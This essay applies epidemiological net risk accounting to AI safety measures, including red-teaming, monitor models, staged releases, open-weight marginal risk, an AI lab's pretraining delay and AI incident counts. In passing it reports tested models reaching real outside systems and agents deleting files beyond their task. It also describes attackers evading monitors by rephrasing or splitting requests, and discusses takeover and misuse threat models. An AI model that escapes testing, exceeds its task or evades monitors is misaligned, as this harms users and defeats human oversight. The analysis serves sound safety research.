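# Net risk accounting for AI safety measures that both reduce and create hazards

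## Offsetting risks and the three AI safety measures examined here

Atrial fibrillation, the most common heart rhythm disorder, makes a stroke about five times as likely. Blood thinners prevent most of those strokes, but they also cause bleeding, sometimes inside the skull. The benefit clearly outweighs the risk for most patients, but this is less clear for people whose episodes are so short and symptomless that only an implanted device detects them. For these patients, *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Johner and Gencer, 2026) puts the effect at three fewer strokes and seven more major bleeds for every 1,000 people treated for a year.

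Many protective measures reduce one risk, called the target risk, but create or increase another, called the countervailing risk. People often compare the two by instinct, and sometimes they don't compare them at all. Net risk accounting means making the comparison explicitly. Epidemiologists have long done this for treatments, vaccines and screening programmes. Some AI safety measures involve the same trade-off, including red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find out what it can do), monitor models (AI systems that watch other AI systems) and staged releases (giving a new model to some users before others).

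### The basic terms

The word "risk" needs defining because drug regulators have used it loosely. A patient might speak of the risk that a drug fails, the risk of the heart attack it should prevent and the risk of side effects. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2010) reports that interviews with 55 people at six European drug agencies turned up no standard definition of either "benefit" or "risk". It replaces both words with favourable and unfavourable effects, each with its own uncertainty.

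Exposure covers who or what a hazard can harm or a measure can protect, how many of them there are, and how intensely and for how long the hazard or measure reaches them. An incidence rate is the number of new harmful events divided by the exposure that could have produced them. Epidemiologists usually count exposure in person-years. In an example from the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, ten people followed for ten years make 100 person-years. Other denominators also work, such as the number of police chases. Jonathan Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites a count of 8,074 chases in California in 1994, of which 1,983 ended in a collision, or about 25 collisions per 100 chases. Without the total number of chases, the collision count would be of little use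 to a police chief deciding whether to allow another.

Absolute risk is the chance that a harm befalls a member of some group over a stated period. Relative risk is the ratio between two groups' absolute risks, and it can look alarming when the absolute risks are tiny:

- Relative: 6 in 20,000 ÷ 3 in 20,000 = 2, an increase of 100%.
- Absolute: 6 in 20,000 − 3 in 20,000 = 3 in 20,000, an increase of 0.015 percentage points.

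In October 1995, a British drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100% compared with older ones, and the warning went out in 190,000 letters. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer recount in *Risk Communication* that many women then stopped taking the pill. Abortions had been falling, but there were about 13,600 additional ones the following year. Pregnancy also carries a clot risk of about 12 in 20,000, twice that of the newer pills. The evidence that the letters caused the rise in abortions is its timing, though the break with the trend was sharp. The warning was a safety measure, and it seems to have had a large countervailing risk.

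Readers who see only a relative risk have to guess the absolute risks. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, gave visitors to the BBC's news site one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version gave only the 50% reduction, and the other gave the fall from 19 people in 100 to 9 in 100. When readers estimated the higher of the two absolute risks, the median error was 11 in 100 for the first version and zero for the second. The comparison was slightly uneven because the first group had to infer a number that the second only had to remember, but that is the disadvantage of reporting only a relative risk. EFSA recommends absolute measures for judging the impact on a population, and relative ones for judging how strongly an exposure and an outcome are associated. Net risk is about impact,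 so it needs absolute figures.

It also needs a counterfactual baseline: what would have happened without the measure. Against that baseline,

net risk = countervailing risk − reduction in target risk,

and a result below zero means that the measure helps. Wiener gives airbag figures that the US highway safety agency published in 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, a net risk of −1,481 deaths. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, which comes to −132. On a count of deaths both helped. But the passenger airbag had killed one child for roughly every five people it saved, and a parent could reasonably want to know more than the total. The evidence on the two sides differs as well. Investigators could identify the 32 children. Nobody could draw up a list of the 164, because a saved life shows up only in comparison with the baseline,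 and someone has to estimate it.

Airbags are an easy case in one respect, because the deaths they cause can be subtracted directly from the deaths they prevent. Strokes and bleeds are different injuries, so subtracting one from the other requires a harm weight, which is a number for how bad one kind of harm is relative to another.

A countervailing risk is also different from a cost. In Wiener's hospital example, treating one patient takes a doctor away from another, which is a cost because an unlimited supply of doctors would solve the problem. A medicine's side effects are a countervailing risk because they would occur even if the supply of medicine were unlimited. AI researchers do not always make this distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings), includes among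 the field's risks both that it draws resources away from other research and that it could create false beliefs about a model's safety. Both matter to whoever sets the budget, but only the false beliefs are a countervailing risk in Wiener's sense, because they would remain even if the research used no resources.

### Where the idea comes from

The complaint that a cure can be worse than the disease is some two thousand years old. According to Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026), in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*, a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration its mandate to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* dates the drug industry's formal methods for weighing benefits against risks to the 1990s, and in particular to a 1998 international working group on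 the safety of marketed drugs. In 2007 the US Institute of Medicine urged the FDA to adopt a systematic approach, and in 2012 the agency committed to one.

The agency adopted a plain table. Its rows cover the disease, the existing treatments, and the new drug's benefits and risks. One column holds the evidence and its uncertainties, and another holds the conclusions and the reasons for them. Most reviews stop at this qualitative stage, but some have to go further. When the agency considered a wider use for the blood thinner ticagrelor in 2019, the trial data suggested that the drug caused more harmful events than it prevented. Eggers and colleagues report that reviewers then weighted the events by clinical importance, re-examined some key uncertainties and approved the new use with more confidence. The weights were the reviewers' own judgements. The European Medicines Agency team had insisted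 that people make the decision, with a method as support.

The other source of these ideas is environmental and safety regulation. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, credit Lester Lave's 1981 book on social regulation with first explaining the "risk-risk" idea. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995) supplied the name "risk tradeoff analysis" and definitions of target and countervailing risk close to the ones above. Sunstein's *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996) gave the example of an asbestos ban that leads companies to use more dangerous substitutes, and called for institutions that would reduce total risk instead of shifting it.

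Wiener rejected two simple rules, "do no harm" and "ignore side effects". He argued that regulators should seek the largest net reduction in risk and also count the cost of the analysis, since they can fail by studying side effects forever. He noted that a better design can avoid some tradeoffs. A weaker airbag kills fewer children but saves fewer adults, while a "smart" airbag might do better on both counts. Regulators therefore often have options besides keeping or dropping a measure.

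By 2002, when Rascoff and Revesz published their critique, Graham was running the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and the method's omissions had practical consequences. Their main objection was that risk tradeoff analysis counted harmful side effects and ignored beneficial ones. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for instance, cut air pollution as intended and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who leaves out such benefits will keep finding that regulation does harm. The objection is sound, and the remedy in principle is simply to count unplanned reductions in harm along with planned ones when calculating net risk.

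### Red-teaming, monitor models and staged releases

Red-teaming means probing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A tester might ask the model for malware, have it try to break into a practice network, or put it in a contrived situation where lying would help it finish a task. Testers often switch the safeguards off to learn what the model could do for someone who got around them. The target risk is that a developer releases, or uses in-house, a model whose dangers nobody has noticed. Red-teaming lowers that risk only indirectly, when the developer responds to a finding by fixing a problem, adding a safeguard or holding the model back.

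The harms can be more immediate. A capable model tested with its safeguards off can do damage if it can escape the test environment, and in 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that models under test had gained access to real outside systems. Thieves can steal a working attack that a tester has written down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that researchers may examine some of a model's circuits and pronounce it safe when the dangerous behaviour is in the others, and treats this false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. Red teaming can create the same false confidence if testers try the wrong attacks.

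A monitor model reads another model's inputs, written reasoning or actions, and flags or blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. It typically scores each case, and cases above a threshold are blocked or sent to a human reviewer. Developers use monitors to catch people who misuse a model and to catch the model itself when it misbehaves, for example by deleting files that its task did not involve. A lower threshold catches more of both but also stops more harmless work. This burdens both the security researcher whose honest question looks like an attack and the reviewer who has to read it. Monitors also create privacy risks, because they have to read the material they guard, including medical records and company secrets, and their logs of flagged cases can be stolen. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which deals with AI in scientific peer review, describes how such burdens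 can fall unevenly, since skilled evaders may adapt to a control while ordinary users continue to bear its false alarms.

In a staged release, selected users get a model first and others get it later or never. The rationale is clearest in computer security, where the skill of finding flaws in a program is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them. A developer may therefore give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Project Glasswing. The target risk is an attack before the repairs are done. The countervailing risk is to defenders outside the chosen group, perhaps a small hospital or a volunteer software project, who must wait while attackers look for comparable tools elsewhere. Whether the delay lowers net risk depends largely on the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If the marginal risk is small, the delay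 prevents few attacks but still leaves the excluded defenders without the model.

AI researchers have started to study such offsets, though mostly for other measures. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examines whether defending a language model against one kind of risk changes its exposure to others, across safety, fairness and privacy. It observes that earlier evaluations typically assessed each of these areas separately or weighed risk against usefulness. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail may lower the chance that AI systems seize power but raise the chance that malicious people use them to cause a catastrophe. It proposes that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of the risk of such misuse. Neither paper gives a net figure for red-teaming, monitoring or staged release.

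### What carries over from epidemiology and what is new

Analysts of AI safety measures can borrow most of their logic from drug review. They can name both risks, state a baseline, divide events by exposure and keep evidence separate from value judgements. Problems with the data make this logic harder to apply to AI.

Epidemiologists estimate effects from many similar people. The main trials comparing newer blood thinners with warfarin, an older one, enrolled 71,683 patients in total. The Harvard study that Wiener cites on how often medical care injures patients used more than 30,000 hospital records and found such injuries in 3.7% of stays. A developer reviewing its testing programme may have only a handful of incidents, each involving a different model with different tools. Even a million conversations with one model would not provide as much independent evidence as a million patients,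 because every copy of the model shares the same flaws and may fail in the same way on the same day.

Medicine also has trouble detecting rare harms. The first contraceptive pills went on sale in the 1960s after clinical trials that were too small to show that they caused blood clots. Observational studies revealed the risk in the 1970s, EFSA notes, and manufacturers then cut the dose. The correction worked, but it depended on women bearing the risk for years. That way of learning is not acceptable for a catastrophic AI harm.

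Adversaries are a further difficulty because, unlike blood clots, they can look for ways around a safeguard. An attacker who meets a monitor may rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or move to another model, so an incidence rate from before the safeguard can be a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem. Eggers and colleagues point out that opioid pills that resist crushing or other misuse can push some users towards illicit fentanyl, which is more dangerous.

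Some of the harms that developers most want to prevent, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help, have never happened. An observed incidence rate of zero does not mean the risk is zero, and it gives an analyst no data for calculating how far a safeguard has reduced that risk. Any number has to come from analogy, partial tests or expert judgement. The question for each step of the epidemiological method, from choosing the comparison to deciding when to stop, is therefore whether it still works when events are few, opponents adapt or the harm has never occurred, and what could replace it if it does not.

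## Choosing the comparison and listing the harms

Working out a net risk starts with choosing a counterfactual baseline. For a blood thinner this is usually easy, because the alternative is an older drug or no drug. An AI developer could often do nothing, do something weaker, wait, or stand aside while a rival goes ahead. The choice of baseline can change whether the net risk is positive or negative, as well as its size.

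### One delay, several baselines

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

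The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how long this would delay dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days. Lifland, who reports the result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is compatible with Anthropic losing up to six weeks against its competitors, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime and dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would.

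If the alternative is that Anthropic starts in November and changes nothing else, the delay's benefits include everything the company fixes in those weeks, plus the two or three days. But one reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the real delay is shorter than six weeks and could be zero. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the company's earlier schedule.

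*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects focused on alignment. Anthropic could also have taken the weaker measure of moving them and still starting in November. Compared with that alternative, the only benefit the delay adds is fixes that would otherwise have come too late. Some of those could matter, since better security in January would protect the new weights from the first day they exist.

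Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the rough agreement is not independent support. If the aim is simply to gain time, the waiting period looks like the better measure, and the case for delaying pretraining depends on what Anthropic fixes before January.

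The rival baseline matters most for a developer that is thinking of stopping altogether. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposed for illustration that things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. The chance of disaster is then 20% or 40%. The careful company's withdrawal raises the risk by 20 percentage points if a rival is certain to go ahead, and lowers it by 20 points if nobody else would. If there is a 50% chance that a rival proceeds, withdrawing leaves the risk unchanged, because half of 40% is 20%.

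This calculation assumes that the careful company finishes first if it stays in the race. If it finishes first only half the time, the risk with it in the race is 30%, midway between 20% and 40%, and withdrawal lowers the risk if a rival is less than 75% likely to proceed. The calculation also assumes that rivals behave the same whether or not the company stays in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. If a rival would slow down in response to withdrawal, the case for withdrawing is stronger. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that a leading company can also pull others towards safer practices. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to put a number on it.

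People also disagree about which alternatives are realistic. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A six-week delay leaves much more risk in place than an enforceable international pause, but probably slightly less than an unrestrained race. An analyst should report both comparisons and say who could bring about each alternative.

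### Marginal risk

Marginal risk applies the same reasoning to the release of a model, with existing tools as the baseline. The idea became prominent in the debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Showing that such a model gives dangerous advice proves little if a search engine gives the same advice. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues therefore asked researchers to describe the threat, then the risk and defences that exist without open models, and only then what open models add. They found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

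By 2026, release frameworks included the test. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) tell developers to compare an open release with existing tools and proprietary models. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them gets lighter checks. Developers should test both the version they plan to publish and the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could produce by retraining the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues also concede that most evaluations still don't make the baseline comparison systematically.

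The usual objection is that small increases can add up to a large one, because each release becomes part of the "existing tools" that the next is compared with. Suppose each of 20 releases raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 10% from its level the day before, and the test allows a 10% increase. Every release passes, but together they multiply the risk by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Two equally capable developers can also each use the other's release to justify their own, since whichever releases second adds almost no risk.

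Tse and colleagues accept the objection and reply that developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. One way to do this is to keep a second, fixed baseline, such as the tools available on 1 January of some year. If the limit is a doubling of risk since that date, the first seven releases in the example pass (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) and the eighth does not (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Developers have to check before each release because they cannot recall published weights.

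The developer of the eighth model might fairly object that it adds no more than the seventh did, and that holding it back achieves nothing if a competitor publishes something similar a week later. This objection is sound for a developer deciding alone, but much weaker for a regulator or a group of developers acting together, because they can hold back the competitor's model too. A lone developer therefore needs the moving baseline, and anyone who can bind the whole field also needs the fixed one.

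### Four ways for a risk to move

Once the alternative is chosen, the next step is to list what the measure changes. Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* sorts countervailing risks by whether they involve the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they affect the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | **Offset:** a test meant to protect companies from AI break-ins lets a model break into a company. | **Transfer:** selected firms get a model early and repair their systems, so attackers turn to a hospital that is still waiting for it. |
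| **Different kind of harm** | **Substitution:** a monitor stops an AI agent from deleting users' files, but its logs expose the same users' private data. | **Transformation:** a monitor protects companies from hackers, but a false alarm costs an innocent security researcher an account and a contract. |

The cell determines the analyst's next step. The analyst can subtract offsets directly, but substitutions need a harm weight first. Transfers need separate totals for each group, because a lower overall count may conceal a worse outcome for people who never agreed to it. Transformations need both a harm weight and separate totals. The boundaries between cells depend on how broadly the analyst defines the groups. For example, if "companies" includes the hospital, the transfer in the table becomes an offset, which hides the unfairness. It is safer to start with narrow groups, since the analyst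 can combine them later.

### A procedure for the list

The classification helps people think of harms, but it doesn't stop them from counting one harm twice. The following procedure deals with both problems.

1. **Write down the alternative, and keep only differences from it.** Thieves might steal Anthropic's current models with or without the training delay. That theft belongs on the list only to the extent that the delay makes it more or less likely.
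2. **Name the groups and fill in all four cells for each.** The groups should include the people who carry out the measure, the model's users, and outsiders who never touch it. Benefits go in as well as harms, including unplanned ones, to avoid the bias that Rascoff and Revesz found in earlier risk tradeoff analysis.
3. **Ask how each party will respond.** *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), by annawang, considers a rule under which developers must test each intermediate version of a model for a fixed period. If the rule also stopped them from training the next version in the meantime, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.
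4. **Follow each entry to an event that hurts someone, and merge entries that end in the same event.** This is the main protection against double counting.
5. **Mark every empty cell as either "examined, nothing found" or "not examined".** A blank could mean either.

The training delay shows why the fourth step is necessary. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses the "overhang" that builds up when a company keeps finding better training methods but does not use them. These unused methods lead to harm only if someone steals them or if the company's capabilities jump once training resumes, so the list should include those two routes and not the unused methods as a separate item. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) notes that this kind of theft could happen even if the company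 never built a dangerous model, so under the first step only the extra theft caused by the delay counts. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful on balance only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained.

The false confidence that red-teaming can create is also easy to count twice. An analyst can subtract it from the benefit of red-teaming or list it as a countervailing risk, but not both.

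### Experiments on models with added defences

*One Risk Down, Another Up* gives direct evidence that reducing one risk in a language model can change others. The researchers compared 32 models, each modified to be safer, fairer or more private, with their originals. They built 18 by applying six defences to three base models, and the creators of various defences had published the other 14. Nine measures covered toxic text, compliance with harmful requests, needless refusals, and several forms of social bias and privacy failure. The researchers looked only at risks that a defence did not target, and excluded 26 comparisons in which the starting risk was near zero and the change was small.

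| Models | Comparisons | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by the researchers | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| Published by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

At the 5% significance level the researchers used, chance alone would produce only about eight clear changes in 166 comparisons, so most of the side effects are real. Among the models the researchers built, fairness defences raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times, while safety defences raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times. The same defence could have opposite effects on different base models.

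Some effects were large in absolute terms. With a privacy defence, a small Llama model failed to refuse 50% of harmful requests, up from 37% without it. A similar amount of training on school mathematics problems slightly lowered that share, so retraining in general probably does not explain the rise. The researchers then repeated the privacy training while holding fixed the parameters of 83 internal units that seemed to affect both risks. The share rose only to 42%, and the defence still met its privacy target. The better design removed part of the tradeoff, as Wiener's "smart" airbag did.

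The choice of test also affected the results. One Mistral model, modified to resist harmful requests, did no worse than the original when the researchers asked directly for private information, but when they tried to extract memorised email addresses, the success rate was 60% higher than for the original. Anyone who had used only direct questions would have marked that cell "examined, nothing found".

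These results don't give a net risk. The tally counts small and large changes equally, and it leaves out the reduction in the target risk. Automatic graders produced the scores, which measure behaviour on benchmarks, not injuries. The researchers ran each model five times but didn't repeat the training, so the results capture randomness in its answers but not any variation between training runs. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the study excluded external filters, so it provides only indirect evidence about frontier models and little evidence about monitors.

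A measure can also work for one group of users and fail for another. Fukui (2026) tested this across languages in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, whose title refers to harm caused by a treatment. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, had seen patients learn to express remorse without changing their conduct. Across four studies, Fukui ran 1,584 simulations of AI agents interacting in groups, varied how many agents had alignment instructions in their prompts, and scored each group on an index of collective pathology.

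In the first study, of 150 simulations, adding instructed agents improved the English-speaking groups by 1.84 standard deviations but made the Japanese-speaking groups worse by 0.77, though the Japanese result was less certain (p = 0.038). In the second study, of 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, the instructions helped in eight languages and either did harm or had no clear effect in the other eight. In the third, of 180 simulations, Fukui tried to correct the problem by telling agents to act as individuals, but those agents became the main source of the pathology.

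In the fourth study's 80 simulations with three families of models, the English benefit appeared in all three, but the Japanese reversal was specific to one model, so language alone doesn't explain the reversal. The second study counts languages with no effect together with languages where the effect was harmful, which may make the split look sharper than it is. All four studies changed prompts, whereas developers also build safety into a model through training. The results don't establish that alignment harms Japanese speakers, but they give developers good reason to treat each language as a separate group in the second step of the procedure and to avoid filling in the Japanese row with English data.

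### Does obedience help the wrong people?

*Misalignment or misuse?* makes the most ambitious claim about shifting risk, that progress on alignment removes one obstacle to catastrophic misuse. It considers future AI systems that surpass humans at virtually all intellectual work, and defines an aligned system, roughly, as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system of that ability might seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned one would not do so on its own account, but it would help an operator who wanted to, and such an operator needs a system that reliably follows orders.

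A simple model shows what follows if both halves of the argument are right. Let *c* be the chance that people can control such a system, *t* the chance of catastrophe if they cannot, and *m* the chance of catastrophe through misuse if they can. Then

total risk = (1 − *c*) × *t* + *c* × *m*,

and better control lowers the total whenever *t* is greater than *m*. With invented values of 30% for *t* and 10% for *m*, raising *c* from 50% to 90% cuts takeover risk from 15% to 3% and raises misuse risk from 5% to 9%. The total falls from 20% to 12%. If *m* were 40% instead, the total would rise from 35% to 39%. The argument therefore doesn't show that alignment is harmful. It shows that the benefit is smaller than the fall in takeover risk suggests, and that the sign depends on who would control the system and what would restrain them.

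Both halves are open to challenge. The paper credits the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin with one objection to the takeover half, that extreme power may serve most goals no better than moderate power and that seizing it has drawbacks. The paper replies that a vastly superior system could take over easily, and that extreme power would be useful for goals without limits in time or space. It calls the case credible but not established, which seems fair given how little direct evidence exists about such systems. If *t* is small, the case for making AI more obedient is weaker too.

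The effect on misuse depends on whom the system obeys. A model that puts its developer's rules above a user's request can be well aligned with the developer and still refuse to help a criminal. This protects against misuse by customers, but not by the developer or a government that controls it. Refusals are also fragile when the weights are public. Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Whoever removes the refusals may then have a model that still follows instructions well.

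*Misalignment or misuse?* accepts that some alignment methods need not increase misuse, and treats the tradeoff as an empirical question whose answer varies by technique. The cross-risk experiments can't settle that question because they measured whether models refused harmful requests, not whether the models had goals of their own. A useful test would apply one technique, then measure how often the model departs from its operator's instructions when it has a reason to, and how much more a malicious operator can accomplish with it. It would also need a baseline for misuse, because current models already follow instructions well enough to help with many crimes. More reliable obedience may therefore make little difference to ordinary fraud, but it could matter much more for a long, secret project such as a coup, where an operator would otherwise need help from many people who might refuse.

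## Counting who and what is exposed

A measure can help one group and harm another because its benefits and harms often reach people through different routes. A vaccine's side effects can affect anyone who gets the injection, but it protects only those who would otherwise have caught the disease. After listing the harms, an analyst therefore still has to count who is exposed to each.

### One vaccine, opposite signs

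In spring 2021 regulators linked AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine to a rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, compared these clots with the intensive-care admissions that vaccination would prevent over 16 weeks. It used infection rates of 2, 6 and 20 per 10,000, roughly the British rates in March, in February and at the peak of the second wave. All figures in the table are per 100,000 people vaccinated.

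| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low rate | Medium rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

Within an age group, the clot risk from a dose is the same at every infection rate, while the benefit rises roughly in proportion to infections. For people in their twenties, the net risk at the low rate is 1.1 − 0.8 = +0.3 per 100,000, which means slightly more harm than good. It falls to −1.1 at the medium rate and −5.8 at the high rate. Harm and benefit are equal at about 3 infections per 10,000. In every older group, the vaccine does more good than harm at all three rates.

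The result for people in their twenties also depends on the 16-week window. In an update a month later, the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) noted that the clot risk arises only at vaccination, while the benefit grows as long as protection lasts. At the low infection rate, the benefit would equal the harm after about 22 weeks if infections and protection held steady. The comparison also leaves out long COVID and the protection of other people.

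The European Medicines Agency's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) presents a similar analysis for the EU. It assumes that the vaccine was 80% effective over four months, uses monthly infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 per 100,000, and counts hospital admissions and deaths as well as intensive care. The agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks overall and grew with age and the infection rate. Several countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, still restricted the vaccine to people above a minimum age, which ranged from 50 to 60. These restrictions are compatible with the agency's conclusion, because a measure can do good overall and still harm one group.

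Whether a measure does more good than harm can also depend on which outcome is counted. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* (Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues, 2021) estimated the effects of offering the vaccine to all French adults from May to September 2021, when other vaccines were also available. Among people aged 18 to 29, it would prevent four COVID deaths and cause 12 from clots. Among people aged 55 and over, it would prevent hundreds of deaths and cause about three. But it would prevent more intensive-care admissions than it caused at every age, because infected young adults are more likely to need intensive care than to die.

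### How to build a rate

Besides counting events and exposure, an analyst building an incidence rate has to choose the time at risk, which is easy to get wrong, and estimate how many events went unrecorded. Brazete, Aguiar and colleagues (2021), in *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines*, give figures for one kind of clot, in the veins that drain the brain:

1. **Numerator.** European authorities had received 169 reports after vaccination with Vaxzevria.
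2. **Denominator.** Health services had given about 34 million doses between 11 February and 4 April. The reporting system does not hold this number, so it has to come from vaccination records.
3. **Time at risk.** The published cases that Brazete and colleagues reviewed began 4 to 26 days after the first dose, so a month per dose is a reasonable window.
4. **Background.** About 15 people per million get such a clot each year without the vaccine. Over 30 days, 34 million people would have about 34 × 15 × 30/365 ≈ 42 cases.
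5. **Detection.** Doctors miss some cases and don't report others. If they had reported only half, the true number would be about 338.

The 169 reports are about four times the expected 42. Brazete and colleagues also conclude that there were more clots than expected, but they compare the reports with the 170 expected over four months (five per million people), which shows no excess. Four months is longer than the period in which health services gave the doses, and it includes many weeks when the vaccine was unlikely to cause a clot. The European Medicines Agency also had to correct a time unit, because the first version of its annex described monthly infection rates as daily, which would make them about 30 times too high.

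The European Medicines Agency's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) describes running the analysis twice, once with the reported clots and once with an adjustment for those presumed unreported. This is sensible when nobody knows the reporting rate.

Another check is that an overall rate must lie between the lowest and highest rates of its subgroups. Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, found that over about a year Vaxzevria's benefits outweighed the clot risk at every age. They report an overall rate of 261 deaths prevented per 100,000 people vaccinated, but their highest rate for any age group is 215. They seem to have added the age groups' rates together. Dividing their total of 14,234 deaths prevented by their 62.6 million doses gives about 23 per 100,000 doses.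 The error doesn't overturn their conclusion, but anyone who used the rate of 261 would greatly overstate the benefit.

### Why AI incident counts mislead

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news reports. The number of incidents they record is roughly

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share reported.

If use triples and journalists become twice as likely to report each case, the number of reported cases rises sixfold even though the technology is no more dangerous. A safety measure can also raise the count by making more cases visible. A company that installs a monitor model may record more misbehaviour the next month only because it couldn't detect that misbehaviour before.

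In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate total harm and exposure separately. They start with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. They then estimate both quantities for two successive periods, using direct measurements if possible and falling back on partial sources, then expert judgement. They give no estimate if the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100.

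The trends in exposure and harm per exposure determine a problem's label. A problem is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. Cases too uncertain to place are "unclassifiable".

The main example concerns conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a reply that encourages these or fails to discourage them. One incident database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful events in those entries rose from two to at least 10,014. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that described problems across many users or chatbots, so the count was almost useless for measuring the trend.

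Mengesha and colleagues instead combined user numbers with OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occur and how well its models respond:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Each conversation became safer while the total number of harmful replies grew, so the label is "mitigating". The simulation gave that label a probability of only 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

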